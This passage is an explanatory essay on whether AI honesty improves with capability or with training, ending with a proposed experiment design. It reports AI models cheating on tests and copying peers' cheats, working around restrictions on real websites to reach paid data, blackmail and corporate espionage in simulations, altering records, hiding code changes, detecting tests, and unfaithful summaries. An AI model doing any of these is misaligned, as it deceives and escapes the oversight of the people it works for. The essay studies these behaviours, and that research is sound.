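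Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this. But he also cites an experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so good behaviour in one set-up may not carry over to another.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in October 2026 that its models had also taken unintended actions outside closed tests. These actions took place on real websites and included working around restrictions to reach paid data. The incidents don't show how common such behaviour is.

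### Whether capability or training makes models more honest

Reasoning can also make models behave better. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models were more likely to choose the honest option if they reasoned before answering. It also cites a 2022 test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, in which a model was 17 per cent less truthful than one about a fiftieth of its size. Those models had learned only to predict text, which contains many popular misconceptions, and the larger one was better at repeating them.

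Training can also change a model's honesty without changing its capability. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), researchers gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, extra training in which 1 per cent of the examples showed bad behaviour. Its honesty score fell by 25 per cent, although it did as well as before on tests of ability. The same training lowered another model's honesty score by only 8 per cent.

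Anthropic's work on blackmail also points to training. In its earlier simulations, leading models took harmful actions, including blackmail and corporate espionage. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced Claude's blackmail to internet text portraying AI as evil, and that it says newer models no longer behave this way. If so, the change did not come from Claude becoming clever enough to see that blackmail was wrong.

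The improvement may also be smaller than the tests suggest. In a report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked during these simulations that they were tests. The company therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency. Anthropic has since described other misconduct on its research blog, such as altering records and hiding a change to code. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous goals, but that it had seen the model willing to misbehave to complete tasks.

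Safety training can make a model less honest in some respects. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that more capable and more safety-trained models were less faithful to material that conflicted with their positions. The gap was 7 percentage points for a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 26 points for a larger one. Softening an argument without saying so may protect some readers, but it misleads anyone who wanted an accurate summary.

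### What a clean test would vary

Developers usually improve capability and training together, so comparing the models they release cannot show which one changed the models' conduct. Suppose that four models cheated at these rates:

| | No honesty training (%) | Honesty training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 30 | 20 |
| Larger model | 40 | 5 |

Without honesty training, the larger model cheats more than the smaller one. Its greater ability helps only because it learns more from that training. Someone who compared last year's smaller model, which had no honesty training, with this year's larger model, which did, would see cheating fall from 30 to 5 per cent and might credit the new model's intelligence while overlooking the training.

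In a clean test, researchers would train models of several sizes on the same text, then give copies of each size different further training: none, training to follow instructions, or training to be honest. They would hold fixed the tasks, tools, rewards for cheating and chance of getting caught, and repeat each combination several times in case one training run turned out unusually well. Outsiders can seldom do this with leading models. Wang and colleagues, for example, could not test versions of their models from before the developers' further training.

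Cheating would also have to be equally easy for every model, because a model that cannot work out how to cheat will look honest. The tasks should therefore include an obvious way to cheat that even the smallest model can use.

To test moral agreement, researchers would vary the training text instead. They could train some models on one society's writings and others on the writings of a society with very different moral views, then see whether the two groups' moral judgments converged as the models became larger. Such convergence would be much better evidence of moral discovery than agreement among today's models, though it could still come from needs that both societies share, such as safety and food.

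The hardest factor to control is whether a model detects that it is being tested. If more capable models detect tests more often, they could behave better in tests but not elsewhere. Researchers would need to compare test results with records of ordinary use, much as the Riverside philosophers relied on students' receipts.
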